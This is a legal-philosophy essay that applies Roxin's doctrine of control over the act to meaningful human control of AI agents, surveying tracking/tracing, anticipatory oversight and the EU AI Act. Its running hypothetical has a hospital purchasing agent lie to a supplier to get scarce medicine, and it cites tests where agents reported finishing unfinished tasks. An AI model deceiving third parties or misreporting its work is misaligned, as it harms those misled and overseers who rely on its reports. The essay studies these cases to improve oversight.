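# Using the Criminal-Law Doctrine of Control over the Act to Define Meaningful Human Control of AI Agents

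## The doctrine of control over the act, and the question about AI agents

Control over the act (in German, *Tatherrschaft*) is a test for identifying the perpetrator of a crime involving several people. The perpetrator is whoever controls whether and how the offence happens. Claus Roxin (1931–2025), a German professor of criminal law, developed the test in his 1963 book *Täterschaft und Tatherrschaft* (roughly, "Perpetration and control over the act"). Most German scholars now accept some version of it. German courts use much of it, though they still also weigh the accused's interest in the result. The International Criminal Court has applied it to militia leaders whose fighters did the killing.

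Lawyers developed the doctrine of control over the act for people who act through other people, but people now also act through AI agents, software that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own means. A debate that began with autonomous weapons has produced the demand that humans keep "meaningful human control" over such systems, meaning control that is more than nominal and supports responsibility. There is no agreement on what this control consists of, although philosophers have proposed two conditions, tracking (how a system responds to human reasons) and tracing (whether its conduct leads back to a responsible human). Criminal lawyers have spent much longer on the related problem of when one person controls what another person, who has a mind of their own, does.

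### Perpetrators, instigators and helpers

The German Criminal Code divides the people involved in a crime into perpetrators, instigators and helpers. An instigator intentionally induces someone else to commit an intentional unlawful act, and a helper intentionally assists in one. An instigator faces the same range of punishment as the perpetrator, but a court must reduce that range for a helper. If the maximum is a fixed term, the helper can get at most three quarters of it. If the perpetrator would get life, the helper's sentence can be as short as three years.

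A less obvious reason for keeping the roles apart is that instigating and helping both depend on someone else's intentional act, and sometimes there is none. Koch (2008), in *Grundfälle zur mittelbaren Täterschaft, § 25 I Alt. 2 StGB*, an introduction for law students, gives the standard case. A doctor hands a nurse a syringe of deadly poison, tells her it is a harmless painkiller and has her inject a patient. The doctor did not instigate an intentional killing, because the nurse did not intend to kill, and did not give the injection either. If the only roles were acting by one's own hand and instigating or helping someone who does, nobody would be guilty of intentional homicide.

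Lawyers closed the gap with the concept of the indirect perpetrator, someone who commits an offence through another person they control, called the instrument. Küpper recounts in *Der Täter hinter dem Täter* that the concept began as a stopgap and that lawyers recognized it before the code mentioned it. The concept was also needed because instigation used to require that the person who carried out the crime be guilty too, so someone who got a small child to commit a crime could not be an instigator either.

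Rotsch (2009), in *»Einheitstäterschaft« statt Tatherrschaft*, argues for replacing the separate roles with a single category of perpetrator, and Austrian law already treats everyone who contributes to an offence as having committed it. That may work well enough for punishing people, since the judge can still adjust the sentence, but it would be of little use for deciding who, if anyone, controls an AI agent. The person who wrote the agent's instructions, the firm that trained it and the colleague who lent it a password have all contributed to what it does, so a single category would not distinguish between them.

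### Two older tests

Under the simplest test, the perpetrator is whoever personally performs the act defined in the statute, such as stabbing, taking or injecting. The test is easy to apply, but it does not count the doctor in the syringe example as a perpetrator, or any commander who gives orders from a desk.

German courts instead looked to the will of the accused. The Reichsgericht, then the highest German court in criminal cases, did so from the nineteenth century, and the Federal Court of Justice followed it after the Second World War. As Czisnik (2021) explains in *Claus Roxins Aufsatz „Straftaten im Rahmen organisatorischer Machtapparate“ aus dem Jahr 1963*, a perpetrator under this test recognizes no will above their own, while a mere participant subordinates their will to someone else's and leaves it to that person whether the act goes ahead. Czisnik suggests that the test may have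 originally appealed to courts because it reached people who had wanted a crime but left some or all of the act to others. In that respect it improves on the by-hand test.

But it can also turn the person who carried out the act into a mere helper, and this led to bad results. In 1940 the Reichsgericht heard the case of a woman who had drowned her sister's newborn child in a bathtub, with the mother's agreement. The judges held that whether someone wants an act as their own depends chiefly on how much interest they have in the result. The interest lay with the mother, who was unmarried, so they considered the woman who drowned the child only a helper. In 1962 the Federal Court of Justice also punished a foreign agent named Staschynskij as a helper, although he himself had killed two exiled politicians in West Germany with a poison pistol on behalf of his intelligence service.

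This reasoning shaped the trials of Nazi criminals. Adalbert Rückerl, who for many years headed the central office for investigating those crimes, found that nearly all the judgments named Hitler, Himmler, Heydrich and others at the top of the chain of command as chiefly responsible, which made the defendants look like executors of somebody else's will. In the Ulm trial of 1958, over massacres in the German-Lithuanian border area, the prosecution charged members of a killing squad as joint perpetrators, but the court convicted them only of aiding. The lawyer Jürgen Baumann complained in 1963 that on this reasoning the crimes of the regime had one perpetrator and sixty million helpers.

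Roxin criticized the Staschynskij judgment in an article of the same year. He objected that it conflicted with the wording of the code, which distinguished the roles by what people do (executing jointly, inducing, giving help), and that it left the boundaries between the roles uncertain. He also argued that interest in the result does not separate the roles, because instigators and helpers usually have a considerable interest in the crime too, or they would not take part. This last objection can be extended to AI agents, though Roxin did not do so. The person who sets an AI agent a goal nearly always wants the result, and the agent has no obvious stake of its own. Under a test of interest, a human would therefore count as in charge of every agent that delivers what somebody hoped for, including agents that nobody can steer.

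### Roxin's answer

For Roxin, the perpetrator is the central figure of the event because they control it, while instigators and helpers are peripheral. According to *Das Strafrecht nach Claus Roxin*, an obituary and survey by his former student Greco (2025), control had been little more than a slogan before Roxin developed it into a system. A person can control an act by performing it, or by acting through someone else whom they coerce, whose error they exploit, or whom they command within an organization. Several people can also control an act jointly when each has a part without which the plan would fail.

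Control through an organization was new. Until then, scholars had worked out indirect perpetration only for deception and coercion, where the person who carries out the act usually escapes punishment, so it is natural to look for a perpetrator behind them. An official who knowingly sends people to their deaths acts under no such error or threat. Hans Welzel, one of the scholars against whom Roxin developed his own system, had called indirect perpetration through someone who is himself a perpetrator an *Unbegriff*, an absurdity, as both Greco and Küpper recall. Roxin replied that if there could be no perpetrator behind a perpetrator, then the head of the service that sent Staschynskij, Eichmann, and Hitler would not count as perpetrators.

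The *Juristenzeitung*, an established law journal, turned the article down because the subject was still delicate. In *Interview of Professor Claus Roxin* (Anastasopoulou, 2020), Roxin said his aim had been just punishment for leading National Socialist criminals. The Federal Court of Justice took up this part of his theory some thirty years after the article, in cases about the former East German leadership.

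Roxin proposed to describe the typical structures of control as they occur in life, because he thought the history of the subject had shown that no exact definition of the perpetrator could settle every case by logic. Greco accordingly calls control a structure of reality, while stressing that Roxin always sought a synthesis of reality and valuation. The factual side makes the doctrine worth trying outside criminal law, since if control is something in the world, one can look for it in places the courts never had in mind. The valuation calls for caution, because some apparent findings of control may really be judgements about who deserves punishment.

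Roxin did not use control to identify the perpetrator of every offence. In the original book he made an exception for offences that consist in breaching a duty from outside criminal law, though he later gave up much of that exception. Towards the end of his life he suggested another for offences that consist in a personal statement, such as an insult. The perpetrator of such an offence is the person whose statement it is, not the secretary who handles it.

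Section 25 of the German Criminal Code lists three forms of perpetration: committing an offence oneself, through another, or jointly with others. It does not contain the doctrine of control over the act, or even the word "control". Koch notes that legislators deliberately left open when someone commits an offence "through another". Without a statutory definition, scholars use metaphors in which the indirect perpetrator borrows someone else's hands or uses a person like a tool.

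Control over the act is an interpretation, and it has critics. Greco replies that those who want to drop it have no better way to express the idea behind section 25, and may be suspected of relying on it without admitting it. He adds that the forms of perpetration only spell out what it means to kill someone or take a thing, which is why Swiss lawyers can accept indirect and joint perpetration although their code has no such provision. If he is right, the doctrine is basically an account of what it is to do something through somebody else, which people also do lawfully all the time.

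The International Criminal Court adopted the doctrine partly because it found the other two tests inconsistent with its statute. Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo Chui, two militia leaders from the Ituri district of Congo, were accused of crimes that their fighters had committed in an attack on a village. The International Criminal Court (2008) rejected the by-hand test because the statute expressly includes committing a crime through another person. It also rejected the test of intent, which would make perpetrators of people who knowingly and intentionally further a group's crime, even though they can be mere accessories under the statute. The judges adopted control as a synthesis of the two tests.

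They also used Roxin's phrase. According to the International Criminal Court's *Decision on the confirmation of charges* (2008), the leader of an organization whose members comply automatically does more than give an order; he "essentially decides whether and how the crime would be committed". Six years later, the trial judges in the same case remarked that every pre-trial and trial chamber so far seemed to have adopted the criterion (International Criminal Court, 2014).

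### AI agents and the proposal

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own means and using tools such as email, code or payments. It differs from a chatbot that only answers, and from ordinary automation, in which a programmer has fixed each step beforehand. By late 2026 consumers can buy agents that browse the web, send email and pay for things through the accounts a user has connected, sometimes without a new instruction. Workplace agents write and test software for hours at a time, alone or in teams in which one agent assigns tasks to others. The user sets a goal and receives a result, and in between the agent makes many choices, such as whom to write to, what to tell them and how much to pay.

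Suppose a hospital is about to run out of a medicine that is scarce everywhere. A manager tells the hospital's purchasing agent, an AI agent with an email account, a budget and access to a courier service, to obtain the medicine by Friday, but does not say how. The agent finds a supplier that is keeping its last stock for emergencies and falsely tells it that patients at the hospital will die over the weekend without the drug. The supplier believes this and releases the stock. The agent then books a courier, who does not know about the lie and delivers the medicine to the hospital pharmacy by Friday.

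If the agent were a human purchasing clerk, German law would treat the clerk as the perpetrator of whatever offence the lie amounts to, because the clerk told it. The courier resembles the nurse with the syringe. The manager is an instigator if she intentionally got the clerk to deceive someone, and an indirect perpetrator if she controlled the clerk in one of the ways Roxin describes, but she may well be neither.

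If an AI agent takes the clerk's place, it cannot be a perpetrator on Roxin's view. When Anastasopoulou asked him about penalties for companies, he replied that only human beings who act culpably can commit criminal offences. He was not speaking of AI, but the same reasoning excludes AI agents. The agent therefore commits no offence that the manager could have instigated, which is the same gap that led to the concept of the indirect perpetrator. Leaving negligence aside, the remaining question is whether the manager committed the act herself through the agent, and that depends on whether she controlled the act.

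This suggests a general test for human control, under which a human controls an AI agent's act if they have the control over it that the doctrine requires a perpetrator to have over an executor's act. In Roxin's terms, the human must hold in their hands whether and how the agent acts. The test is an inference from the doctrine, not part of it, because Roxin wrote about human executors and offences, while the test applies to AI agents and must also cover acts such as lawful purchases and harmless emails.

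The test applies to one act at a time, so a single instruction may give the manager control over the purchase but none over the deception. She plainly decided that the hospital would try to buy the medicine. It is much less clear that she decided whether anyone would lie to the supplier, and she certainly did not decide what the lie would be.

Criminal law also has terms for people who contribute to a crime without controlling it. An instigator prompts a crime but leaves someone else to decide whether and how to commit it. Someone who types a goal into an agent and walks away may be in much the same position, because they cause everything that follows but control little of it. A colleague who only supplies the agent with a password looks more like a helper. Neither comparison is exact, because the legal roles presuppose a human perpetrator, but both show why starting or equipping an agent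 is not enough to control it.

Who is liable after a harm is a separate question from whether anyone has control now, while the agent is still at work. Roxin built the doctrine for the question of liability. A court applies it to an offence that someone has completed or at least attempted, and control is only one of the elements the court must find. In Koch's checklist for indirect perpetration, control belongs to the objective side of the offence. The accused must also have intended the offence and known the circumstances that gave them control. The checklist then covers unlawfulness and guilt.

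So a person can control an act without being liable for it. If the agent had bought the medicine honestly, with the manager approving each message, the manager would have controlled the purchase and committed no offence. An instigator, by contrast, faces the same penalty as the perpetrator without having controlled the act.

The two questions partly overlap. When a court finds that the doctor controlled the injection, it finds that he had control when the nurse gave it. An observer with enough information could at that time have identified the facts that gave him control. This is the best reason to think that a doctrine of liability might also work as a test for control in advance. But the court is asking about a known act. On Monday, the manager cannot ask whether she controls the lie to the supplier, because it has not been told yet. She can ask only whether she would learn of such a step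 before the courier leaves and whether she could still stop it.

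## What existing definitions of meaningful human control require

### From weapons to AI in general

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has launched it, so anyone who wants humans to control it has to explain, before the launch, what that control consists of. Richard Moyes of the British campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, when he called on the British government to regulate these weapons. Wood (2026) recounts in *Ethics and Information Technology* that Moyes wanted a robust definition of human control "over individual attacks", but that he and his group gave only a brief idea of what it would require.

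In 2015, the American security scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a three-part definition of meaningful human control, which the slides *Uncertainty and Meaningful Human Control* (2021) reproduce. They use the word "meaningful" to exclude cases such as an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. Third, the design and testing of the weapon and the training of its operators ensure effective control over its use. A hospital could adapt this definition to an AI purchasing agent fairly easily, but it would still have to decide how much information is enough and how much training is proper, because the definition specifies neither.

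The phrase soon spread beyond weapons. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) lists discussions of automated cars, surgical robots, smart homes, medical diagnosis and social media moderation.

### Tracking and tracing

Much of this later work builds on a definition by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology. Their paper, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. On that theory, the mechanism behind the action must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. An agoraphobic who cannot go outside to help somebody fails the first requirement, because the phobia would keep them inside however good the reason for going out. A victim of brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio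 and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act, and they adapt both requirements to it.

The first condition, tracking, requires a system to be demonstrably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". Under a test taken from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, a system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. Good results alone do not show this. One image classifier distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake, but it did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A system under meaningful human control has to track the relevant facts as well as the relevant people's reasons.

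The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to be responsible at the moment of the crash, but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

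Neither condition requires anyone to be close to the act in space or time. Some critics of autonomous weapons, such as Peter Asaro, want a human to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, although they doubt that the weapons of their day could meet the two conditions on an open battlefield.

In the hospital example, the purchasing agent tracked some of the manager's reasons well. If she had needed a different medicine, it would presumably have looked for that one. Suppose she also has a reason not to lie to suppliers, as most managers would. If the agent would have told the supplier the same lie whether or not she had that reason, then it tracked her reasons when it made the purchase but not when it lied.

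The result changes if the manager has no scruples. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. They conclude that the weapon satisfies both conditions because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are wrong. By the same reasoning, a manager who wants the medicine by any means may have meaningful human control over the lie, while a decent manager with the same agent does not. Criminal lawyers also look for control in people who have used it badly, so this result is less strange than it sounds.

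More seriously, the definition does not settle whose reasons count, and they may be the designer's or the legislature's instead of the user's. If the vendor had trained the agent never to make a false statement, and the hospital had missed its deadline as a result, the agent would have tracked the vendor's reasons and could still count as under meaningful human control. A court that applies the doctrine of control over the act has to name the person who controlled it, but a system can satisfy the tracking condition without anyone identifying that person.

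Tracing does require a person with both kinds of understanding, and often there is none. Suppose the vendor's engineers know that the agent sometimes invents facts under a deadline, but assume that customers check its messages. The manager knows she answers for the hospital's purchases, but does not know that the agent invents facts. Then neither the engineers nor the manager has both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar case, in which programmers know a weapon's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, while commanders feel responsible but overestimate the weapon. In their view, such a weapon is outside meaningful human control.

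Better information could close this gap without giving the manager any more power. If she reads a warning from the vendor on Monday and accepts that complaints will come to her, she has the understanding that tracing requires, but she may still be unable to see or stop the lie on Wednesday. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven word the tracing condition, it requires only understanding, though they would object that tracing is meant to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes.

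### Four design properties

Cavalcante Siebert and Lupetti's group, which included van den Hoven, tried to turn the two conditions into properties that engineers could build into a system. These properties are proposals rather than findings, because the group arrived at them by brainstorming across disciplines and sorting the ideas.

The first property is an explicit domain of morally loaded situations in which the system ought to operate. Car makers already define the roads and conditions for which they design an automated driving function, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add moral limits to these technical ones. A hammer, for instance, can be used as a weapon but ought not to be. Second, the humans and the AI need compatible representations, which roughly means that their models of the task and of each other's part in it must fit together. Third, a person's responsibility should be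 proportionate to their ability and authority to control the system. Fourth, the AI's actions should be explicitly linked to the actions of humans who are aware of their responsibility.

For the purchasing agent, the domain might exclude stock that a supplier is keeping for emergencies. The manager and the agent would need the same understanding of "obtain". A log could link every message to an instruction from someone who knew she would be responsible for that message. The third property adds most to tracking and tracing, because a hospital that wants to hold the manager responsible for the agent's messages would have to give her the means to read and stop them. But the property gives no measure of "commensurate", so it is unclear whether an hour's notice is enough, or whether she needs to see every message or only the unusual ones.

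### When reasons do not settle what to do

Philosophers have also questioned what counts as a relevant reason for tracking. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tries to resolve an ambiguity between motivating reasons, which people in fact act on, and normative reasons, which really count for or against an action. He argues that a system should track normative reasons. On that reading, the unscrupulous manager's agent no longer passes the test, because her willingness to lie is not a good reason to lie.

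A system that ignores what people actually want may be overbearing. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, imagines a gambling addict who tells a self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. He has no good reason to go, but it is far from clear that the car should refuse.

Kozlovski's main objection is that even good reasons often fail to single out one option. For example, someone may have to choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist when neither is better and the two are not exactly equal. Restricting a system to normative reasons does not help, since these are often the reasons that leave the choice open. A moral domain like that of Cavalcante Siebert's group excludes some considerations, but the same problem can remain among the rest. Another proposal ranks reasons by their distance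 from the single action, so that a passenger's lasting interest in safety overrides a momentary wish to speed. Kozlovski finds that this does not solve the problem either, and such a ranking would indeed not settle a choice between two reasons at the same distance.

The hospital may face such a choice. Some of its patients need the medicine now, and the supplier is keeping its stock for emergencies elsewhere. If the reasons do not settle whether to press the supplier, an agent that presses and an agent that holds back may both respond to them properly. It then matters who made the choice, and a test of responsiveness cannot show that. The doctrine of control over the act addresses this question.

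### Limits set in advance

Wood objects that the best-known demands for meaningful human control rarely specify what it would look like in practice. Those that do can amount to a "ban in disguise". A requirement that a human control each attack rules out fully autonomous weapons by definition, along with existing anti-missile systems that must react faster than people can. Defenders reply that they never meant this. Heather Roff, who helped develop the concept with Moyes, wrote in 2024 that it concerned processes and rules that humans create and govern, and had never been an argument for direct physical control.

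Wood also rejects tracking as a condition, using the example of an office thermostat that senses how warm its owner feels and adjusts the heating. When the owner wears a thick sweater, the thermostat lowers the temperature, although a visitor with a medical condition may fall ill in the cold. The thermostat cannot respond to this moral reason for keeping the office warm, but Wood insists that the owner still controls it and has just forgotten the visitor. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can partly answer this, because they accept that a system may miss important moral reasons and still track those of the person who deploys it. Their answer does not cover an owner who cares about the visitor but forgot to change the setting.

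In place of tracking, Wood proposes that people control a machine if they understand it well enough to foresee what it will do and to limit its possible effects. Suppose an anti-tank weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander can limit its effects by sending it only to places without building sites or farms, or only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. The commander then controls the rules the weapon follows but not each shot. Wood calls such a machine "will-extending". A system that recommends targets to people who habitually defer to it is "will-offloading", even if they press every button themselves.

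This test is more practical, and it rightly classifies the deferential button-pusher as lacking control. But it works better for weapons with few options than for AI agents. A weapon with a range of five miles cannot hit a city fifty miles away, whereas an agent with an email account can write almost anything to anyone. The manager could limit the agent to approved suppliers and standard messages, but that would make it somewhat less useful.

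Wood also separates control over a tool from control over its results. A soldier who throws a grenade controls the grenade but not where each fragment lands, and someone who fires blindly into the air controls the gun, though badly enough to be a crime. In the hospital case, this would mean that the manager may control the agent while nobody controls the lie. That separation may be acceptable for weapons, because fragments make no choices. But an AI agent chooses whom to contact and what to tell them, and control over the agent in general doesn't explain who, if anyone, controls those choices.

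### Anticipatory oversight of agents

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, September 2026) applies the idea of advance limits to AI agents. It uses the example of a research leader whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour. She loses the benefit of having an agent if she approves each message, but she may notice harm too late if she only reviews overall patterns from time to time. Over a week, the agent declines many meetings, mostly with students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. Each refusal has a plausible reason, and the pattern is not visible in any one of them.

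Baum and colleagues explain this by distinguishing proximal reasons, which bear on one action, from distal reasons, such as the leader's lasting commitment to her students. An agent can respond well to proximal reasons and miss distal ones. They therefore want the leader to write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts work. The agenda states the agent's purposes, the limits on what it may do, the considerations that should guide it where the limits leave a choice, and the triggers for handing a decision back to a human. She later inspects what the agent has done and revises the agenda.

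*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) had proposed something similar for weapons. The proposal is based on the advance care directive, in which patients state how doctors should treat them when they can no longer decide for themselves. Commanders would authorize a system's later actions after studying it in simulations, which engineers could slow down or speed up to a pace humans can follow.

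The hospital manager's agenda might forbid false statements and require the agent to ask her before it requests stock that a supplier has reserved for emergencies. If the agent obeyed, she would learn about the reserve and decide whether to request it before the agent sent anything. If the agent ignored the rule, Baum's group would call this a failure of compliance, for which the vendor is accountable.

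Baum and colleagues also use the agenda to answer a worry that Veluwenkamp raised about his own proposal. If good reasons are reasons for everybody, then knowing that a system tracks them doesn't tell us whose reasons it tracks or who is responsible. They say that the reasons in an agenda belong to a person's roles. The research leader has to protect confidential work as a member of her institution and look after students as their supervisor. This answer works for one person with a recognizable role, but they leave aside cases in which several people direct an agent or several agents negotiate with one another.

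Baum and colleagues combine oversight with what they call strict moral answerability. If harm occurs within the scope of the leader's role, she owes an explanation even if she did everything right, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. She deserves blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. This answerability does not depend on control over the particular act, and they acknowledge that handing dozens of items an hour to an agent is "precisely the renunciation of such control". A person could therefore exercise anticipatory oversight faultlessly and still not control the act in Roxin's sense.

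They also discuss the objection that agendas and inspection records may produce only an illusion of control. They concede that their requirements don't prevent this illusion, but reply that it becomes easier to detect when the agenda must state reasons, not just boxes to tick, and inspectors must look for patterns across many actions. Another objection is that the leader's standing will depend on luck, since nobody can foresee every case an agenda should cover. They answer that she owes an explanation whether or not she is lucky, and that luck affects only how good that explanation can be.

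Current agents may not be reliable enough to support anticipatory oversight. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, which would undermine any inspection based on those reports. They conclude that if high-risk agents need anticipatory oversight but cannot yet support it, people should delay deploying them.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, a category that depends mainly on what people use a system for. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret their output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy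 and context of use. Under Article 26, the organization that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence.

Article 14 goes further than tracing because it requires the power to intervene as well as understanding. But a stop button helps the manager only if she learns about the lie in time to change the outcome, and the article does not require that she find out by then. The article probably wouldn't cover the purchasing agent anyway, because the Act doesn't list buying supplies as a high-risk use.

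Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until December 2027 at the latest for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The date from which a provider must comply therefore depends on the outcome of that proposal.

There is still no treaty on autonomous weapons, though states have discussed them for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts there now prefers the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood suspects that some states found "meaningful human control" too political. The group's 2025 draft would require that the effects of such weapons be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using them,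 a requirement close to tracing.

The parties to the convention met in Geneva from November 16 to 20, 2026 to consider whether to start negotiating binding rules. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wanted the rules to prohibit systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia. Russia blocked formal negotiations, and the 128 countries in the talks will continue discussions until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

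### What a better definition would have to deliver

The hospital example suggests four things that a better definition would have to provide:

- a threshold that turns words such as "sufficient" and "commensurate" into a yes or no for a particular act, such as the lie to the supplier;
- a named person who has the control, since "at least one human" somewhere between the vendor and the hospital could be almost anybody;
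- a moment at which that person must have control, such as before the supplier releases the stock;
- a result for cases in which control is shared or only apparent, as when the vendor and the manager can each stop the agent, or when the manager approves messages that she does not read.

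## Control by command, and whether an AI agent is a tool or another actor

Roxin described several kinds of control, and command looks most like what a user does when giving an AI agent a task. Will-domination, in the narrow sense used here, means control by commanding an executor who is coerced or not responsible.

In an example of coercion, a robber holds a bank clerk's daughter hostage and orders the clerk to empty the safe. The clerk knows what she is doing and takes the money with her own hands. But German law excuses people who break the law when that is the only way to avert an immediate danger to their own life, limb or freedom or that of someone close to them. The robber decides whether and how the clerk empties the safe, so he is an indirect perpetrator and she is his instrument. If he had instead offered her a share of the money, however large, she would have remained fully responsible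 and he could not have been an indirect perpetrator.

In the other standard case, the person who carries out the act cannot be guilty, such as a young child or someone whose mental illness keeps them from seeing that the act is wrong. In Germany, nobody under fourteen can be guilty of a crime, so an adult who sends a five-year-old to take a purse from a café table is the perpetrator of the theft.

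Lawyers can explain the adult's control legally or factually. The legal explanation is that the law relieves the child of responsibility, so the adult must be responsible instead. The factual explanation is that a five-year-old does what the adult says without really understanding it. Both give the same result for five-year-olds, but they can differ for older children, and they differ sharply for AI agents. No AI agent is responsible under German criminal law. If this lack of responsibility were enough to give control to the person issuing the orders, everyone who started an AI agent would control everything it did.

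### The uncle and the eleven-year-old

In BGH (2023), Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) had to choose between these explanations. Eisele's *Strafrecht AT* (2024), a case discussion for law students, sets out the facts. A woman had moved into a women's shelter because she feared sexual violence from her husband. The husband's brother collected her eleven-year-old son from the father and told the boy to kill her once he was back at the shelter. The boy was to take a sharp knife from the kitchen in the evening, when she was asleep. The uncle showed him a video of a man stabbing someone, explained that the law could not punish a boy of his age, and promised him sweets, the return of his confiscated toys and a motorbike. He let the boy choose the time. The boy only pretended to agree, because he feared he would not see his mother again if he refused. She had already left the shelter, so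 the plan came to nothing, and the boy later told her about it.

Some scholars held that anyone who gets a child to commit a crime is an indirect perpetrator, because the law treats all children as not responsible, whatever the individual child understands. Others held this only where the particular child lacked insight or self-control. The Reichsgericht had once accepted that an adult could be a mere instigator if the child's understanding was sufficient, though perhaps not complete.

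The BGH decided that an adult acts through a child only if the adult in fact steers what happens. Courts have to assess this case by case, especially whether the child is mature enough to see that the act is wrong and to act on that insight. Children will nearly always have a deficit that gives the adult control. The uncle, however, would have lacked control even if events had gone as he imagined. He did not doubt that the boy understood how wrong it is to kill one's own mother, and he did not try to disguise that wrongness. He left the time and the details entirely to the boy. He also expected the killing to happen in an unfamiliar place, where he knew he would have no influence. His conduct therefore amounted only to attempted instigation of murder.

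The case note *Zur Abgrenzung der mittelbaren Täterschaft von der (versuchten) Anstiftung* (2024) describes the test as one of actual steering power, as opposed to control that the law ascribes to someone. Bode (2024), in *Anm. zu BGH, Beschl. v. 13.9.2023*, considers the reasoning new and open to criticism. Eisele agrees with the case-by-case approach but suspects that the judges may have had another motive. As an indirect perpetrator, the uncle would have gone unpunished, because it was uncertain when the boy would act and so the uncle had not yet begun an attempt. At that early stage, German law punishes a failed instigation of a serious crime but not a failed effort to act through an instrument, so denying that the uncle had control allowed the judges to convict him. This possible motive is a reason not to read the decision as a neutral observation about control, though the facts the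 judges relied on do not depend on it.

The decision matters for AI agents because it separates control from the executor's lack of responsibility. No AI agent is responsible, so lack of responsibility cannot distinguish an agent that somebody controls from one that nobody controls. But one can still ask who chose the time and details, and who could influence the event once it began. The comparison is weaker because the judges also relied on the boy's maturity and did not say whether leaving the time and details to him would have been enough by itself. It is hard to say what would correspond to maturity in an AI agent, because an agent may explain well why lying is wrong and then lie in its next message.

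The judges also assessed the plan as the uncle imagined it, because the charge concerned a crime that never happened. But the boy never meant to obey, so the uncle would have had no control even if he had planned every minute. A test of control over AI agents has to be based on what the agent will actually do, whatever its user believes.

### Software as a tool

A person can be an indirect perpetrator through an AI agent only if the agent is something a person can act "through" in the sense of section 25. Teichmann (2026), in *„Mittelbare Täterschaft“ durch kompromittierte Systeme*, argues that software does not qualify. He writes about attackers who use malicious scripts and botnets (networks of hijacked computers), and considers them direct perpetrators who commit the offence themselves by means of a tool.

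He starts from the wording of section 25, where "another" is commonly read to mean a human being. Indirect perpetration also requires the executor to be a person, because the person in the background gains control through some deficit in the executor, such as error, coercion or lack of guilt. A bot has no such deficit. It carries out commands without deciding anything, it makes no mistakes in the relevant sense, nobody can threaten it, and legal rules are not addressed to it.

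Teichmann accepts that an attacker steers a botnet from far away, but he denies that distance makes the attacker an indirect perpetrator. A direct perpetrator can also act from a distance, for example by sending a command over a network. The distinction depends on whether another human being stands between the attacker and the result. If every remote effect counted as acting "through another", using a tool would no longer be a separate category.

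He applies the same reasoning to attack software that selects targets or obtains further access rights on its own. The more adaptively a system reacts, he writes, the less it helps to treat it as a person. He would handle its autonomy with two other requirements of criminal law. The attacker's intent must extend to what happened, and the result must realize the danger the attacker created rather than come about in an atypical way. German lawyers call the second requirement objective attribution.

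Coco (2026) writes in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* that most international criminal lawyers also regard AI as a tool. They treat even the most advanced autonomous weapons as means of warfare and look for the human behind them. Coco distinguishes crimes committed *with* AI, which remain attributable to humans, from crimes committed *by* AI, in which a system acts so autonomously and unpredictably that the crime may be impossible to trace to any person's wrongful act.

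The tool view prevents people from escaping liability by blaming their software, but it settles the question of control too quickly. According to Teichmann, attackers control the act because they send the commands and start the process. This is convincing for a script that deletes every file in a folder. The hospital manager also starts a process when she tells her purchasing agent to obtain the medicine by Friday, but calling the agent her tool does not show that she decided anything about the lie to the supplier.

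The difference is clearer if the manager suspected that the agent might lie and did not mind. For code that runs by itself, Teichmann asks whether the attacker created the danger as planned and at least accepted the result. A prosecutor could try to use this standard to treat the manager as the direct perpetrator of the deception. That may be a fair result for liability, but accepting that something may happen is different from controlling whether and how it happens. A manager who did nothing about her suspicion had no more power over the agent than one who trusted it.

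### A category between subject and object

In *Sobre una adecuación del derecho penal ante los conflictos* (2025), Roberto Navarro-Dolmestch, a Chilean professor of criminal law, rejects the choice between persons and things. He argues that modern criminal law recognizes only subjects, who commit crimes, and objects, which subjects use to commit them. A conventional gun is an object because it does nothing until somebody fires it. AI systems fit this category badly because they can act without a person operating them and can choose between courses of action. In his example, a person holds a smart gun that itself decides when to fire, which makes it unclear whether the person or the gun did the killing.

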